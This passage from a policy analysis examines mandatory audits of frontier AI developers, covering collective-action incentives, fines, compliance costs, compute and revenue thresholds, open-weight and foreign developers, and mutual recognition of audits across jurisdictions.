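Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by refusing. B is in the same position, so both refuse and each earns 4, although each would earn 8 if both accepted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A mandate changes the outcome if refusing it costs a company more than 2 units on average, or $20 million if each unit is $10 million. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for the first audit it skips, so the fine alone wouldn't be enough, though most large companies have other reasons not to break the law openly. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day would exceed $20 million in three weeks.

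Customers could have the same effect without a law. If hospitals and government agencies bought only from inspected developers, and their business was worth 3 units to each company that qualified, each company would do better by accepting inspection, whatever its rival did. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies win such contracts. But customers have less influence over a developer that uses its best model only internally. They also care mainly about harm to themselves, and the victims of a biological weapon may not be customers of the company whose model helped make it.

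Developers' behaviour so far doesn't fully fit either account. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators though no law required it, so volunteering can't always be against a developer's interests. But Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent in working with outside assessors, and that Meta and Chinese developers were among those that hadn't signed the EU Code of Practice. Reputation seems to lead some companies to grant access on terms they find acceptable, but it can't force an unwilling company to do so.

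### Whether the uninspected companies are the dangerous ones

The benefit of wider coverage depends on how risk is distributed among developers. Suppose there are eight developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and inspection halves that chance. With no inspections, the chance of at least one accident is about 15%. Inspecting two developers lowers it only to 13%, but inspecting all eight lowers it to 8%.

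Now suppose the two leaders each have a 6% chance and the other six have 1% each. The total starts at 17%. Inspecting only the leaders lowers it to 11%, and also inspecting the other six lowers it to 9%, so most of the benefit comes from inspecting the leaders.

Nobody knows which example is closer to reality. The leading companies tend to develop new abilities first. A company a year behind may reach them with weaker safeguards, but by then others have had a year to prepare. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who have worked at the leading companies can use what they learned to test less capable models later. This is a good reason to start with the leaders, but the knowledge helps only if the followers eventually let auditors in.

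### What an audit would cost

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely, partly because they measure different things. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from a think tank that generally favours free markets, describes an official estimate for California's privacy rules, in which economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total, to set up its risk assessments. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, an article with the same title on the forum LessWrong, gives $21,874 to $32,810 for the first year of another part of the rules, with later years costing 15% to 30% as much. These figures are for ordinary businesses, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of frontier audits.

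European estimates are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might evade the EU AI Act, cites compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some systems and as much as 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the first figure to a 2024 paper by Koh and colleagues. It uses the figure to argue for automating compliance, and a higher cost strengthens that argument. The 17% is hard to believe for a frontier developer, since a company that spent $1 billion on development would have to spend $170 million on compliance, hundreds of times the price of a basic audit.

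The only cost estimates here for frontier audits come from Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that could sell such audits. The table compares the direct costs for a company at Illinois's revenue threshold with those for a much larger one.

| Estimate | Cost | Share of 500 million in revenue | Share of 20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | $6,768 | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
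| EU AI Act, some systems | Up to €400,000 | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| AAL-1 audit | $300,000 to $600,000 | 0.06% to 0.12% | 0.0015% to 0.003% |
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more | 0.2% or more | 0.005% or more |

The smaller company pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue, but even an AAL-2 audit at the minimum price would take only 0.2%. For a company with $10 million in annual revenue, an AAL-1 audit could take 6%. Brundage and colleagues accept that small startups that can't afford a basic audit might decide not to launch a product.

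Comparing the cost of an audit with a developer's revenue can exaggerate the burden, though. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million. A company that could raise that much could probably raise another $600,000 for an audit, so for now the cost of computing power is a far greater barrier to new competitors than the cost of an audit. If training costs fell to $10 million, the same audit would add 6%, and the objection would be much stronger.

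Delaying a release could cost a developer more than the audit itself. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a four-week delay would cost about $150 million in sales. An annual audit like Illinois's needn't delay any release, but a compulsory evaluation before release could. Large companies would lose the most money from a delay, but a startup might go out of business.

### Whether a mandate protects the leaders

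Established companies may welcome rules that they already follow. A Fudan University commentary on Amodei's policy essay says he is telling investors that Anthropic's early compliance is an advantage. A company that already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators would lose little if its rivals had to do the same.

But Anthropic's proposals don't look designed mainly to burden small companies. In 2025, it suggested covering companies with about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026, it had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. But the spending threshold stayed at about $1 billion, which would cover the best-funded newcomers, who are also the most serious competitors.

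The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want to spare small companies. Representative Scott Franklin said it focuses on a "handful of companies" and not on startups, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Whether a law achieves this depends on the criteria it uses to decide which developers are covered.

### Where thresholds go wrong

Ideally, a law would cover developers whose models are dangerous. But finding out which models are dangerous requires testing them, and the law is supposed to determine who must allow those tests. Legislators therefore use criteria that are easier to measure.

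A company can estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But compute becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the American threshold and only just above the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic and the EU use.

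A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Only a handful exceed 10²⁶ today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will probably be well behind the best models by then. The threshold could therefore cover harmless models and still miss a dangerous one trained with less compute.

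Fine-tuning makes it even harder to tell which developers are covered. Illinois counts the compute used for the original training plus any later modification, so a small team that slightly adapted a huge model might not know whether it had become a frontier developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* considers a cut-off at 15% of the original training compute. To exceed it for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have to spend more than about $15 million on fine-tuning, which only large organisations could afford.

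Accountants already measure revenue, and it shows roughly what a company can pay. But a revenue test misses companies that build a powerful model before they have anything to sell, and it takes effect slowly. The engrossed Illinois bill, which predates the governor's signature, counts revenue from the previous calendar year and then gives a new large developer 90 days to hire an auditor. If a startup released a model in March 2028 and earned $600 million by December, it wouldn't need an auditor until about April 2029.

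The revenue threshold can also be too broad, because Illinois counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. A small AI subsidiary of a supermarket chain would pass $500 million on the chain's grocery sales alone, though the law would apply only if the subsidiary trained a frontier model. Anthropic proposes counting only revenue from AI.

**Spending.** A spending test covers a startup before it earns anything, but companies can argue about which costs belong to AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act addresses one such argument by counting AI development costs regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts. New York's narrower test exempts models that cost $100 million or less in computing, according to Levi and colleagues. As computing gets cheaper, this test could exempt increasingly powerful models.

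Capability is the criterion for coverage that is closest to the actual risk. The EU can classify a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of evaluations or a Commission decision, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. Brundage and colleagues also define the frontier by performance. They acknowledge that their definition would miss a model trained on biological data that was dangerous in biology but did badly on general tests. Its one-year limit could also include far too many or too few systems if the pace of progress changed.

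Any cutoff will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how easily officials can change it. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and says a capability test may eventually make more sense. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but Congress would have to change the law to cover a dangerous model that needed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A better rule would allow changes in both directions and let technical staff quickly exempt companies that clearly pose little risk, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

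### Three developers

Three invented companies make the differences easier to see. The first is a large laboratory that keeps its models' weights secret, the second is a newcomer with rich investors and almost no sales, and the third is a foreign company that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

| | Large closed laboratory | Well-funded newcomer | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
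| Training operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue, all from AI | $20 billion | $10 million | $300 million |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $800 million |
| Illinois audit | Yes | No, too little revenue | No, too little compute and revenue |
| Anthropic's proposed evaluation | Yes | Yes, because of its spending | No, too little revenue and spending |
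| FRONTIER Act audit | Yes, plus continuing assessment | No, too little revenue | No, too little compute |

All three rules cover the large laboratory. The newcomer has a more powerful model than most companies in the world, but in Illinois it would owe only the basic duties of any frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would exclude it too, because the Act covers only developers with both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Anthropic's proposal covers it because either revenue or spending is enough.

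Anthropic's approach seems better. A company that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI can afford a basic audit, and its lack of customers isn't evidence that its model is safe. If the law used an "either" test for a light audit and kept the deepest inspections for the largest companies, it would cover the newcomer without treating it like a lab with 2,000 times its revenue.

None of the three audits covers the third company. If the company offered its model in Europe, the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, because it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The company might also grow past the American thresholds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes many of its models' weights, raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026). A developer with that much money could easily start spending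 more than $1 billion a year.

### Models anyone can download

A legal right to white-box access would add almost nothing once a developer has published a model's weights. Outsiders can then fine-tune the model, read its activations and test it for as long as they can pay for the computers, without permission or a contract. The developer can't edit what these outsiders publish.

Audit access could still add a great deal before an open-weight model is released. A closed developer can switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. If an evaluator finds a serious problem a week after release, it is too late to keep the weights private.

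An open-weight developer's internal records would still be private. Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models and say that only part of their proposal applies to open ones. A sensible exemption would therefore be narrow. Open-weight developers would not have to provide access to models that are already public, but they would need some outside testing before a release that could be dangerous.

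### Developers in other countries

Crowell & Moring observes that the American state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, wherever the company is based. But a company with no American offices or assets might ignore a fine, because it would be harder to collect. In the engrossed Illinois text, a large developer that never files its disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

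Inspection is even harder. Brundage and colleagues note that China restricts sending important data abroad, and that American export controls and investment reviews can block access in the other direction. As of January 2026, they knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release.

This weakens the collective-action argument. If American law covers developer A but cannot reach B, A is in its worst position in the payoff table, earning 2 while B earns 10. In practice, A would lose less if concerns such as security or quality kept its customers from switching to a foreign model.

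Governments have some influence over foreign developers through what they buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, especially in health and defence. A state could also require local cloud companies to host only audited models, but people could still download unaudited models and run them on their own machines. A domestic mandate can therefore reduce the risk from the companies it reaches even if it doesn't cover every developer. Anthropic's proposal also includes defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks that would help "wherever the capability originates".

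### One audit for several jurisdictions

A company that sells everywhere could face several audits that cover similar questions. If four jurisdictions each required a separate $600,000 audit every year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay $2.4 million a year, or 0.48% of revenue. If all four accepted one shared $600,000 audit and each added $100,000 of local checks, the total would fall to $1 million, or 0.2%. Shared audits would also free scarce evaluators to work on other companies.

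Illinois's Act lets a developer follow an approved federal regime instead of the state's own rules, but a developer that then breaks the federal rules also breaks Illinois law. The Act has no similar provision for audits required by other states or countries.

If more American states require audits, they should be able to recognize one another's fairly easily. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and New York's. Mutual recognition with the EU would be harder, because an Illinois auditor checks whether a company has met its disclosure duties, while an evaluator under the EU Code tests the model. Neither report could replace the other. A shared audit would have to cover both, using the stricter requirement wherever they overlapped.

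Companies might look for the most lenient jurisdiction whose audits other jurisdictions accept. Illinois guards against this by accepting only requirements at least as strict as its own. Regulators could also inspect each other's auditors and keep the right to reopen a case. Even then, a mistake in a shared audit would mislead every government that relied on it, so governments might want a second team to repeat the most important tests.

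Mutual recognition might also allow audits in countries that won't admit foreign inspectors. A Chinese auditor could examine a Chinese developer on the developer's premises, following an agreed method, without sending the underlying data abroad. Other governments would have to trust the auditor, which seems unlikely at first. They could start with joint tests of released models, as the countries in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have done, and see whether their results agree.
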